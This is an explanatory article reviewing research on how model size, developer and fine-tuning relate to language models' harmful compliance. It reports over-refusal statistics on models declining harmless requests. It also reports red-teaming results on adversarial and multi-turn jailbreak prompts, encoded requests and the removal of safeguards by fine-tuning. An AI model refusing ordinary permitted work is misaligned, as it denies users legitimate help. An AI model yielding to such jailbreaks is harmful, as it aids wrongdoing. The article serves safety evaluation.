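# Model size and harmlessness in large language models, and why some fine-tuned models are less safe than the models they came from

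## What is being compared: size, harmlessness and the stages of training

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools run on such models. Developers usually train them to refuse harmful requests, such as writing working malware or planning a burglary, but models differ considerably in how often they comply anyway.

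Several research groups report that larger models give harmful help less often than smaller ones. Several also report that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, sometimes produces a model that gives harmful help more often than the original. *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) reported both findings from a survey of 70 models. Other groups find no trend with size, or find that larger models give harmful help more often.

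People choosing a model want to know whether a small one that runs cheaply on their own hardware is riskier than a large one, or whether size matters less than who trained it. People adapting a model want to know whether it will still refuse the requests its original developer trained it to refuse. The answers depend on what "larger", "harmful" and "the model it came from" mean, and researchers use all three terms rather loosely.

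### Parameter count

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Most of these are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes as the strengths of the connections between a network's nodes. The "7B" in a model's name means seven billion parameters. The count depends on which parameters are included. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, worked with models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, not counting the embedding. The embedding is the table that turns words into numbers, and it takes up a bigger share of a small model than of a large one.

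For years, parameter count was a tolerable guide to how capable a model was, but it is a worse guide now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation while the model answers, rather than from size alone. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how poorly size can predict ability. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The previous generation's model of the same size scored 49.2, and Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, scored 36.2. Part of the gap comes from the Think model's training to reason at length before it answers, which the parameter count does not reflect.

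Size is also harder to measure in mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each piece of text. A model with 200 billion parameters might use only 20 billion at any one step. Anyone plotting size against harmlessness has to choose between these two counts, which here differ by a factor of ten.

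Developers of closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service, often keep the models' sizes secret. Al-Kaswan and colleagues, for example, had to leave such models out of their size analysis for this reason. Evidence about size therefore comes mostly from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and excludes some of the most capable and widely used systems.

### The stages of training

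Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that this objective does not account for human values or preferences. It also does not teach the model to respond to a user. A pretrained model given a question about picking locks may answer it, or it may continue with more questions about locks, as a forum page might.

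For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the main pretraining run. They followed it with 100 billion tokens of text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a shorter run on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter model, and everything after them took about nine. They deliberately included examples of instructions and worked reasoning in the second stage, so a model with no training as an assistant may still have been trained on plenty of assistant-like text.

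The next stage is instruction tuning, which *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) describes as fine-tuning a pretrained model on instructions and questions paired with suitable outputs. The training adjusts the model's parameters to make each output more likely after its request, and the model learns to follow requests in general. People can write the pairs by hand, but it is cheaper to use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

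Safety training uses much the same methods, but with examples or preferences that teach the model to decline or redirect harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues took 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful ones paired with safe replies, most of them refusals. A few hundred such examples, about 3% of the total, made the model substantially safer with no significant loss on standard tests of ability. Models can also learn to refuse by accident. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, inherited some of ChatGPT's refusals.

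Developers name these later stages, together called post-training, by method rather than purpose:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the model imitate good answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows it pairs of answers and pushes it towards the better one.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) has it try answers and rewards the good ones.

The order of training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares pretrained models with their later versions. One of its models, OLMo 2, went through SFT, then DPO, then RL. Apertus 1.5 went through SFT, RL, DPO and a final alignment stage, and one branch of Olmo 3 skipped SFT. Developers can add safety examples at any of these stages, so "Instruct" in a model's name means that it follows instructions, but doesn't show whether it was trained to refuse harmful requests.

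Training can continue after a model is released. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them to teach the model legal vocabulary, another language or a house style, or to make it refuse less. This is called benign fine-tuning when the new data contain nothing harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove, and that developers cannot recall these models after release. A developer's published safety results describe the model as it was released, so versions fine-tuned later need their own tests.

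### Helpful, honest, harmless

Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic supplied much of the vocabulary for the aims of post-training when they called an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful system clearly attempts the task. An honest one gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence and does not overstate its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory content, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, ideally recognises disguised requests for such aid, and takes care with sensitive advice. They add that what counts as harmful varies with people, cultures and circumstances, so any harmlessness score depends on which harms someone chose to count.

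The last criterion covers two rather different things, unpleasant language and practical help with wrongdoing. For the two findings, harmlessness covers both and means a model's tendency not to give content or help that would cause harm.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user wants help with something harmful. Askell and colleagues avoid this conflict in their definition by asking for help only "as long as this isn't harmful", but training data do not include that condition. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two separate sets of human choices between pairs of replies. In one, workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers then treated as the worse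 one. The researchers used these choices to train preference models, which score replies to provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

A preference model that had learned mainly helpfulness or mainly harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, because it had learned nearly the opposite of what the other required. Mixing the two sets of training data fixed most of this, and larger preference models worked better with the mixture. Likewise, the assistants that Bai and colleagues trained for helpfulness alone were far easier to lead into harm than those they trained for both.

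*Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) objects to treating helpfulness and harmlessness as a zero-sum contest, and counts harmlessness as a necessary part of being helpful. That seems right for a model's behaviour as a whole, and the mixed training of Bai and colleagues supports it. It is less persuasive for a single request to plan a bank robbery, where the user either gets the plan or doesn't.

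### Two senses of "base model"

Ettinger and colleagues use "base" for a model before any post-training, as in Olmo 3 Base. Others use "base model" for whatever model someone started from, which may already be an assistant trained to refuse some requests. Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, follows the second usage. Its *Model Cards* documentation explains the description files that accompany models. In those files, the "base_model" field names the model or models from which a fine-tuned, compressed or merged model was made. The sample entry is Zephyr-7B-beta, itself a chat assistant. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* labels the same field "Finetuned From Model".

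Model names are little help in telling which models have only been pretrained. Qwen3-8B-Base is a pretrained model and Qwen3-8B is the assistant, but Olmo-3-1025-7B is also a pretrained model and its name has no such label. It is clearer to avoid the word "base" and use the terms *pretrained model* and *parent model*. The parent model is the one that someone fine-tuned, whatever training it had already had.

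Suppose a company releases a pretrained model called Heron, which fulfils 30 out of 100 harmful requests and gives rambling or off-topic replies to most of the rest. The company's own assistant, Heron-Chat, has had safety training and fulfils 4. A second company fine-tunes Heron-Chat on customer-service conversations to make Kestrel, which fulfils 20. Whether Kestrel is less safe than its base depends on which model "base" refers to. Kestrel fulfils five times as many harmful requests as its parent, Heron-Chat, but fewer than the pretrained Heron.

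Now suppose the second company had started from the pretrained Heron, taught it only to follow instructions, and ended up with a Kestrel that fulfils 55. This Kestrel is also "less safe than its base", but it had no safeguards to lose and has become better at doing what people ask. The remedy here is to add safety training, whereas in the earlier case it was to protect the first company's safety training during fine-tuning.

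Published studies differ in whether the parent model had safety training before it was fine-tuned. Bianchi and colleagues started from LLaMA models that had only been pretrained. Al-Kaswan and colleagues write that a Llama "base model" has built-in guardrails, so that parent must have had safety training.

Pretrained models are also hard to test, because their behaviour depends heavily on the text around the request. Askell and colleagues gave their pretrained models 14 invented conversations with a polite assistant before the request. The models then often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the conversations contained a refusal. The same models could have scored differently with a different introduction.

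### How a test turns replies into a rate

A harmlessness test starts with a list of harmful requests. Many tests use plain requests, which ask for the harmful thing directly. Others use adversarial prompts, whose wording or wrapping is meant to get past a model's refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful requests in 14 categories to each of 16 models. A judge, which is a classifier or another language model, then labels every reply. Their judge, GPT-5.5, matched the human verdict on whether the model had complied in 95 of 100 replies, though judges do make errors and some make many more. From the labels come three rates:

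- **Harmful compliance rate:** the share of harmful requests that the model actually fulfils. Papers on adversarial prompts call it the attack success rate.
- **Refusal rate:** the share of requests that the model declines to answer.
- **Over-refusal rate:** the share of harmless requests that the model declines because they look like harmful ones.

A model that refuses 60% of a list of harmful requests does not necessarily comply with the other 40%, so its refusal rate does not determine its compliance rate. An invented test of 100 harmful requests shows why.

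| What the reply contains | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and nothing else | 60 | 60 |
| No refusal, but a harmless alternative | 25 | 5 |
| Nonsense, or an answer to some other question | 10 | 3 |
| A warning, then the harmful answer | 3 | 20 |
| The harmful answer, with no warning | 2 | 12 |
| **Refusal rate** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Harmful compliance rate** | **5%** | **32%** |

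The two models refuse equally often, but Model B gives harmful help more than six times as often. These figures depend partly on how answers with warnings are counted. Al-Kaswan and colleagues count them as harmful, since the user can ignore the warning. If such answers didn't count, the rates of harmful help would be 2% and 12%. The row for nonsense answers matters when comparing models of different sizes, because a weak model can have a low rate of harmful compliance simply because it fails at the task. That harmlessness disappears as the model improves.

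Li and colleagues found that models sometimes announced a refusal and then answered anyway, or promised an answer and then did not give one, so they labelled each reply by the help it actually gave. Overall, models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in another 4%, and a study has to decide how to count the partial answers. In 39% of the replies that did not comply, the model gave some safer help instead. In a further 2% of cases, a filter on the provider's side blocked the request. Such a filter protects users of the service but is not included when somebody downloads the weights. Compliance ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models in the test, to 38% for Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode.

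Measuring over-refusal requires a second list, made up of harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues give "How can I kill weeds?" as an example of what a model with too much safety training may decline. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) pairs a standard harmful set with 500 everyday requests and combines the refusals on both into one score. The paper reports marked over-refusal in most models after safety training. But a score built from refusals alone has the same weakness as the table above, since Models A and B would score the same if they declined equally many harmless requests.

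*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) avoids this by checking replies to harmful prompts for unsafe content. It defines the over-refusal rate as P(refusal | benign prompt) and the harmful compliance rate as P(unsafe output | toxic prompt). The second rate is slightly broader than fulfilling a request, since a reply can contain something unsafe without doing what the user asked. Across 21 open-weight models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for 11.7% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but produced unsafe content for 29.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. These comparisons are between models from different developers, so they do not rule out a trade-off within a single training run,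 and Bianchi and colleagues saw one when they kept adding safety examples to the same model.

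## Surveys of many models at once

In a survey, researchers send the same harmful requests to many released models and look for a pattern in the results. They can cover dozens of models because they don't have to train any themselves. But released models differ in much more than size, so a trend across them could have several causes.

### 509 requests for harmful code

Al-Kaswan and colleagues at Delft University of Technology wrote 509 plain requests for harmful programming by hand: 155 about malware, 189 about unfair or dangerous uses (biased code, phishing, attacks on other AI models) and 165 about copyright. The requests fall into 26 subcategories. The researchers tried drafts on a model, followed up new topics that came up in its replies, and threw out requests that were vague or also had an innocent use.

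The survey covered 70 models from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models through one interface. It excluded models built for role-play and any that cost more than $1.60 per million tokens, which ruled out the most expensive commercial models. The known sizes ran from 3 to 504 billion parameters. Each model produced ten samples at its usual setting for randomness. In a side experiment on ten models, changing that setting and three similar ones made little difference to how harmful the replies were.

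Each reply got one of four labels:

- a refusal
- a refusal that came with harmless information
- a harmful answer with a warning
- a harmful answer with no warning

Three of the researchers independently labelled 1,000 replies and agreed almost perfectly (0.95 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). They then used these replies to train and check an automatic classifier, which labelled the rest. The classifier agreed with the human labels less closely (about 0.82) than pairs of people agreed with each other (0.91 to 0.95). If the classifier's errors were random, they would tend to weaken a correlation with size rather than create one.

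The labels record willingness, so malware counts the same whether or not it runs. This helps when comparing sizes, because a small model doesn't look safe just because it writes bad code. A model that couldn't answer at all did count as refusing, which would make small models look safer, but the survey found them less safe.

The Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models rarely gave harmful answers. They also rarely refused outright, usually offering something harmless instead. OpenHermes-2-Mistral-7B, which hardly ever refused, was near the bottom at 65th out of 70. Models specialised in code did not stand out as a group, with one ranked 20th and another 62nd. Results also varied by topic. Requests about watermarks, remote-access tools and attacks on AI models got harmful answers close to half the time, whereas most replies about malware in general were refusals or came with warnings.

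### How much the correlation shows

Al-Kaswan and colleagues then compared each model's size with how often it gave each type of reply. They used Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Squaring it gives the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. The first column of figures below is theirs, and the other two are calculated from it. The last column shows how many models would be needed for a correlation of that strength to pass the usual 5% significance test, counting each model as one data point.

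| Type of reply | Correlation with size | Variation accounted for | Models needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer, no warning | −0.27 | 7% | 54 |
| Refusal | 0.21 | 4% | 88 |
| Harmful answer with a warning | −0.11 | 1% | about 320 |
| Harmless information | −0.01 | 0.01% | about 38,000 |

Size therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in harmful answers given without a warning. Someone choosing between two models would learn very little from their parameter counts about which one gives fewer such answers.

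Even the 7% may be due to chance. The paper gives neither a significance test nor the number of models with known sizes. The correlation for harmful answers would be statistically significant if at least 54 of the 70 models had published sizes. That is possible, but the 70 included models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI whose sizes are secret. With exactly 54 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from almost zero to about −0.50. The correlation for refusals would not be significant even if all 70 sizes were known.

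These calculations also slightly overstate the evidence, because they treat every model as independent when many are closely related. The Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models behaved very similarly, for instance, so another of them adds less information than a model from a new developer. If the line was fitted to raw parameter counts, a few very large models may also have a lot of influence on it, because a model with 504 billion parameters is so far from one with 7 billion.

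The evidence is weaker still for the claim, in Al-Kaswan and colleagues' abstract, that larger models "tend to be more helpful". Only the label for harmless information combines help with harmlessness, and its correlation with size was −0.01. The correlations suggest that the replies that were no longer harmful mostly became refusals. All 509 requests were harmful, so the survey also can't show whether larger models refuse more selectively or refuse more of everything. Al Hasan and Biswas found that a model can do one without the other.

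The researchers count answers with warnings as harmful, but they don't report the correlation between model size and the harmful compliance rate, which combines harmful answers with and without warnings. That correlation may be weaker than the −0.27 for unwarned answers, because answers with warnings had a weaker link with size.

### Below five billion parameters

Two other surveys looked at small models, the kind that people run on phones and laptops. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models trained to follow instructions, from 15 families and with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They asked each model 70 harmful questions, first directly and then with 11 kinds of adversarial prompt. A classifier judged the replies.

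On plain requests, 37% of the models complied more than half the time. Model size had almost no correlation with the average harmful compliance rate (+0.11, not significant, adjusted p = 0.51). This is Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' rank order, so a few very large models don't distort it.

This +0.11 is not directly comparable with the −0.27 from Delft, and both could be right. The Delft figure is for plain requests, while 11 of the 12 conditions in Wang and colleagues' average were adversarial. The two surveys also barely overlap in model size, since the smallest model of known size at Delft had 3 billion parameters.

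The average also combines opposite trends. For two kinds of adversarial prompt, larger models complied significantly more often, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50. Wang and colleagues think this is because a model has to understand such a prompt for it to work. To check, they scored how relevant the replies were, and the model families that seemed to resist complicated prompts best tended to give the least relevant replies. The MobiLlama models complied with more than half of the plain harmful requests but less than 10% of those spread over several turns of conversation, apparently because they lost track of what the user wanted.

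Other features of the models predicted compliance with plain requests much better. The correlation with the number of tokens in the training data was −0.49, so models trained on more text complied less. The correlation with scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, was −0.71. But on adversarial prompts that unfold over a conversation, models with higher MMLU scores complied more (+0.54). A buyer choosing a small model for public use should therefore test it on both kinds of request, because a model that scores well on one could score badly on the other.

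Wang and colleagues suggest that training on more text exposes models to a wider range of inputs and makes them harder to confuse. That might explain why these models cope better with strings of random characters, but it less obviously explains why they refuse plainly worded requests. Developers who can pay for trillions of tokens can also pay for safety training, so the token count may partly reflect their budgets.

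Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, ran a smaller study of 13 models under 4 billion parameters and three with 7 or 8 billion. They used five existing lists of plain requests and five kinds of adversarial prompt. On plain requests, they saw a slight tendency for larger models to be safer, but concluded that size was not the main factor. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, complied far more often than Llama 3.2 and MiniCPM models of about the same size.

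Yi and colleagues also say the advantage of larger models is greater on adversarial prompts, but Wang and colleagues found the opposite for some such prompts. Wang and colleagues' larger study is more convincing here. Yi and colleagues read the trend off a chart of 16 models and give no coefficient, and some of their other results don't fit it well. When they tested defences on four badly affected small models, the largest, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, complied most often under both kinds of adversarial prompt before any defence was added.

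The two studies also differ in overall compliance. Yi and colleagues found compliance rates of around 10% or lower on plain requests for the Llama, Phi, MiniCPM and Qwen models, while Wang and colleagues found a rate of 27% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Wang and colleagues used different questions and a different judge, and their list includes requests for legal, financial and health advice, where people may disagree about what is harmful. Rates from different surveys can't be pooled into one chart of harm against size.

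### Longer conversations

*SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in conversations of up to five to seven turns, with a language model playing the user. The simulated users had 32 different personalities and tried to get harmful content from a general chatbot, a financial adviser or a medical adviser. Each tested model had 900 conversations, for a total of 6,300, and GPT-4o judged whether any turn had broken a policy on violence, sexual content or misinformation.

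Researchers at Microsoft found "no apparent trend" between model size and safety. The Llama 2 models were the safest, though they also refused a lot, and GPT-4o, which the researchers took to be the largest, did not stand out. They attributed the differences between families to how highly each developer had prioritised safety.

Their data fit that explanation, but seven models are too few to rule out an effect of size. With seven data points, a correlation must reach about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, so a trend like the Delft one would not have been statistically significant. GPT-4o also complicates the comparison because its size is not public and it graded its own conversations as well as those of the other models.

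### Phare and the commercial models

The surveys so far cover mostly open-weight models. Phare, a set of tests run by the company Giskard, includes many more commercial models. Giskard sells testing and security products for AI systems, so it benefits when customers believe they can't judge a model's safety without tests. Google DeepMind, the European Union and Bpifrance, a French public investment bank, also fund its research. There is no sign that the funding helped Google, whose models did badly on some of the tests.

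*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with messages from people who want approval for something risky. In one example, a user is proud of eating fewer than 1,000 calories a day. A reply counts as unsafe if it encourages the risky behavior or plays down the danger, and as safe if it expresses concern, suggests an alternative or declines to advise. The share of safe replies ranged from 70% to nearly 100% across the models.

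GPT-4o did better than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Gemini Pro did better than Gemini Flash. But several of the smaller models from Anthropic and Mistral did as well as those companies' larger models, or better. Le Jeune and colleagues concluded that a model's size and generation both affect its performance, but that neither fully determines it. Unlike in the Delft test, none of the users here ask for help with a crime, so a model that is very good at refusing to write malware could still do badly by, for example, congratulating someone on a dangerous diet.

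By December 2025, the company had added reasoning models and tests with adversarial prompts. In *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, Berenstein (2025) reported that larger models were statistically better at resisting requests for harmful content, though the gap between sizes had narrowed. This category now included dangerous instructions and criminal advice. He found no meaningful correlation between size and resistance to adversarial prompts. Less capable models did better on prompts that hide a request by encoding it, probably because they couldn't decode it.

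Giskard's later results page, *In-depth Analysis*, covers more than 50 models and is more favourable to large ones. It describes larger models as "generally safer", with encoded prompts as the notable exception. It gives no coefficient for size, so the strength of the trend is unknown. The page makes similar remarks about newer models and about models that people prefer in head-to-head comparisons, and the trend lines it displays for those have R² values (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.00 and 0.01. The fit may be better for some individual tests, but "generally safer" clearly doesn't have to mean a strong trend.

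"Larger" is also vaguer here than in the other surveys. For the closed models, a comparison has to rely on estimates of their size or on which model the company sells as larger.

The differences between companies were much easier to see. Berenstein reported that every Anthropic model resisted adversarial prompts more than 75% of the time, while every Google model except Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted them less than 50% of the time, and one resisted only 27%. In July 2026, when Phare had grown to 71 models, Giskard's *Choosing safer LLMs* described the gap between providers as widening.

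### What comes along with size

Even if the trend towards harmlessness in larger models is real, it could have little to do with size itself. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that their own result could have another explanation, because an organisation that can afford to train a very large model can probably also afford more safety work. The large models would then be safer because of who made them, and a small model from the same organisation would be about as safe.

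The individual results that Wang and colleagues published allow a rough check of this idea. The table below shows average compliance with plain requests for their 12 smallest and 12 largest models, and separates four big companies from everyone else.

| Developer | Under 1 billion parameters | 3 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 17% (5 models) | 18% (8 models) |
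| All other developers | 56% (7 models) | 43% (4 models) |
| Everyone together | 39% (12 models) | 26% (12 models) |

The larger models look clearly safer overall, but the difference disappears among the big companies' models. Much of the overall gap arises because these companies made eight of the 12 larger models but only five of the 12 smaller ones. Some gap remains among the other developers' models, but there are just 11 of these, and the four larger ones range from 16% to 76%. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the developer mattered far more than whether a model had half a billion parameters or four billion.

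Release date also complicates comparisons by size. The first Gemma models gave more harmful answers than Gemma 2 in the Delft survey, and Le Jeune and colleagues found newer generations safer than older ones at comparable sizes. If the small models in a survey are older, they will look less safe because of their age. If they are newer, as when a company releases a phone-sized version of last year's large model, the survey could hide a real safety advantage of larger models.

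Models of the same size can differ greatly in harmlessness because of their training data. Wang and colleagues compared three models of 1.5 billion parameters, all distilled from the same family of teacher models. The one trained on ordinary reasoning examples complied with an average of 29% of harmful requests, plain and adversarial combined. The two whose training data included reasoning about safety complied with 7% and 2%. Developers seldom publish their data in enough detail for a survey to take it into account, and Wang and colleagues warn that undisclosed differences between models limit what they can conclude about causes.

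Some of the harmlessness measured in a survey may come from filters outside the model. Al-Kaswan and colleagues noticed that certain Google models would begin an answer and then break off with a stock apology, apparently because a separate program had checked the text. OpenAI's service sometimes flagged a request and returned an error. The researchers counted the blocked replies as harmless, so their results partly reflect the filters.

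These filters probably had little effect on the correlation of −0.27, because most of the models with filters were closed models of unknown size, which the calculation left out. Al-Kaswan and colleagues expect that including closed models would strengthen the trend, since they are generally believed to be larger and also tended to be more harmless. But closed models also tend to have filters and rich companies behind them, so adding them would not make the cause of the correlation any clearer.

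A survey could deal with some of this by estimating the effects of size, developer, release date and training data together, but these surveys calculate correlations for one factor at a time. It is simpler to compare models from the same developer and generation, though even then the relationship between size and compliance varies. In Wang and colleagues' results, compliance with plain requests fell from 76% for the StableLM 2 chat model with 1.6 billion parameters to 19% for the one with 12 billion. Among the first SmolLM models, it rose from 49% at 135 million parameters to 71% at 1.7 billion.

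## Comparisons within one model family

Comparing models from one developer and generation avoids several problems with surveys. The models usually share a design, much of their pretraining text and a release date, and one company decided what they should refuse. If the smaller models still comply with harmful requests more often than the larger ones, differences between companies can't be the reason.

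Models in one family can still differ in training as well as in parameter count. A developer may give each size its own safety training, or spend more effort on the largest model. It may also distil the small models from a large one, in which case they can learn to refuse some of the same requests.

"Family" is also a loose term. Comparisons of Llama models often take the small ones from Llama 3.2 and the large one from Llama 3.1 or 3.3. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. A comparison across the DeepSeek-R1 sizes therefore includes models from three developers.

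### From HarmBench to a wider range of sizes

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues published an influential early result in 2024 with their test, HarmBench. According to Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, they tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no link within a family between size and resistance to adversarial prompts. They argued that training data and procedure mattered more. The models are now old, and the range left out most of the sizes that run on a phone.

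Pal, an independent researcher, tested twelve models ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each received 400 plain requests about cybercrime, misinformation, fraud, harassment and topics related to weapons of mass destruction. Pal then sent the same requests inside published adversarial prompts and used a classifier to determine whether each reply complied. The table gives the harmful compliance rates for the ten models whose sizes are public.

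| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 16.8% | 65.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% |
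| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% |

In both the Qwen and Llama families, larger models complied less often with both kinds of request. Some of the drops are small. The two smaller Qwen models differ by three percentage points on plain requests, which could be chance with 400 requests per model. The drop from 7 to 72 billion parameters is too large to be chance.

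Two models don't fit the trend. Phi-3.5-mini complied with adversarial prompts less than half as often as Llama 3.2 3B, which is nearly the same size. Mixtral complied more than twice as often as Llama 3.1 70B. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters at each step, and its result fits the trend better if only those 13 billion are counted. It is also the oldest model in the test, so weaker safety training could explain its result equally well.

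### Why percentage points mislead

Adversarial prompts raised the compliance rate of the smallest Qwen model by 59 percentage points and that of the largest by 11. The two models started from very different rates, and an equally strong effect changes a rate by many more points when it starts closer to 50%. The more than fivefold difference between the increases is therefore not a reliable measure of how much more sensitive the small model is to these prompts.

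Pal therefore compares odds, meaning the share of requests a model fulfils divided by the share it doesn't. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the calculation goes like this:

- On plain requests, the odds are 0.018 / 0.982 = 0.0183.
- On adversarial prompts, they are 0.126 / 0.874 = 0.144.
- The adversarial prompts multiplied the odds by 0.144 / 0.0183, or about 7.9.
- The natural logarithm of 7.9 is 2.06, and this is the log-odds shift.

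The smallest model's odds of complying rose from 0.134 to 2.42, a factor of about 18 (a log-odds shift of 2.90), while the large model's rose by a factor of 7.9. The smallest model was therefore more sensitive, but by much less than it appears when the changes are measured in percentage points. If its odds had also risen by a factor of 7.9, its compliance rate would still have gone from 11.8% to 51%, a rise of 39 points, compared with 11 points for the large model.

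All twelve shifts fell between 1.7 and 2.9. They averaged 2.3 for the six small models and 2.0 for the six large ones, but this gap may come from classifier errors. If the classifier wrongly marked 1% of harmless replies as harmful and missed 10% of the harmful ones, the true averages would be almost identical. Adversarial prompts seem to have weakened the small and large models to a similar degree, and the small ones complied more often mainly because they started from a higher rate.

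The two tests ranked the models in nearly the same order. A developer could therefore use plain requests to compare these models, but the results would badly underestimate how often adversarial prompts succeed against any of them.

### How much of Pal's trend comes from size

Pal ran the models below 8 billion parameters on a single graphics processor, after compressing them to four bits per parameter. The larger models ran on commercial services with no known compression, different settings and possibly filters. Compression and settings can both affect refusals, so the gap between a 7-billion and a 72-billion-parameter model could be partly due to how each one was run.

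Two pairs avoid this problem because both models in each pair ran locally in the same way. Compliance with adversarial prompts fell from 70.8% to 51.2% between the two smaller Qwen models, and from 65.6% to 53.8% between the two smaller Llama models. These drops look like good evidence that size affects compliance.

However, the small models often gave muddled replies that neither refused nor clearly complied, which the classifier had trouble judging. One person re-checked about 80 replies per model. Their agreement with the classifier (where 1 is complete agreement) fell from 0.91 for the largest Qwen model to 0.71 for the smallest. Across the twelve models, higher compliance was strongly correlated with lower agreement.

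Pal tried a harsh correction, which assumed that the classifier had wrongly counted every muddled reply as harmful. The small models as a group still complied much more often than the large ones. But the difference within the two well-matched pairs nearly disappeared, with rates of 39.7% and 38.9% for the Qwen models and 40.9% and 36.4% for the Llamas. The rate for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen was 11.2%. So most of the remaining difference is between local and hosted models, which differ in both size and how they are run.

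The correction probably goes too far, since some muddled replies do contain harmful help. Phi-3.5-mini also ran locally in compressed form and did fairly well, so compression doesn't make every small model perform badly. Still, this was one person's project from a hackathon in June 2026, and Pal acknowledges that some of the published percentages for muddled replies can't come from counts out of 400. Pal says the obvious next experiment is to run one model both ways.

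### Gemma 3 on new prompts

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found the opposite trend in Google's Gemma 3 family. They suspected that models had seen the older public tests during training, or had become too good at them for the scores to differ. So they had a language model write new harmful prompts based on recorded incidents and existing collections, and kept 1,768 of them. The unsafe rate below is the share of replies that a judge considered unsafe.

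| Gemma 3 model | Unsafe, new prompts | Unsafe, older tests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.2% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| 4 billion | 8.6% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| 27 billion | 14.5% | 7.8% | 0.3% |

The four models scored almost the same on the older tests, but on the new prompts the two larger models gave unsafe replies about twice as often as the two smaller ones. Most of the increase came between 4 and 12 billion parameters. The small improvement from 12 to 27 billion could easily be due to chance, which can produce a gap of up to about 2.5 points on a test of this length.

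In replies to a separate set of prompts, Deniz and colleagues noticed that the largest model often put a disclaimer before a harmful answer. When asked how to exploit a colleague's fear of letting the team down, the smallest model refused, while the 27-billion-parameter model gave a strong warning and then explained how to do it, with suggested wording. The researchers don't report how often this happened, so it is unclear how much of the increase this pattern explains.

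Some of the smallest model's harmlessness may come from being less capable. It avoided false answers to factual questions only 46% of the time, compared with 86% for the largest. In another published example, a request for ways to get a post past moderators, the smallest model tried to help but gave only general advice, so the judge marked the reply safe. The smallest model also refused more harmless requests, though not enough to account for the whole gap.

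The researchers favoured prompts that models disagreed on, so the differences are probably larger than they would be on a random sample of harmful requests. They chose the prompts using other models, including Gemma 2, so there is no obvious reason the selection would make the larger Gemma 3 models in particular look less safe.

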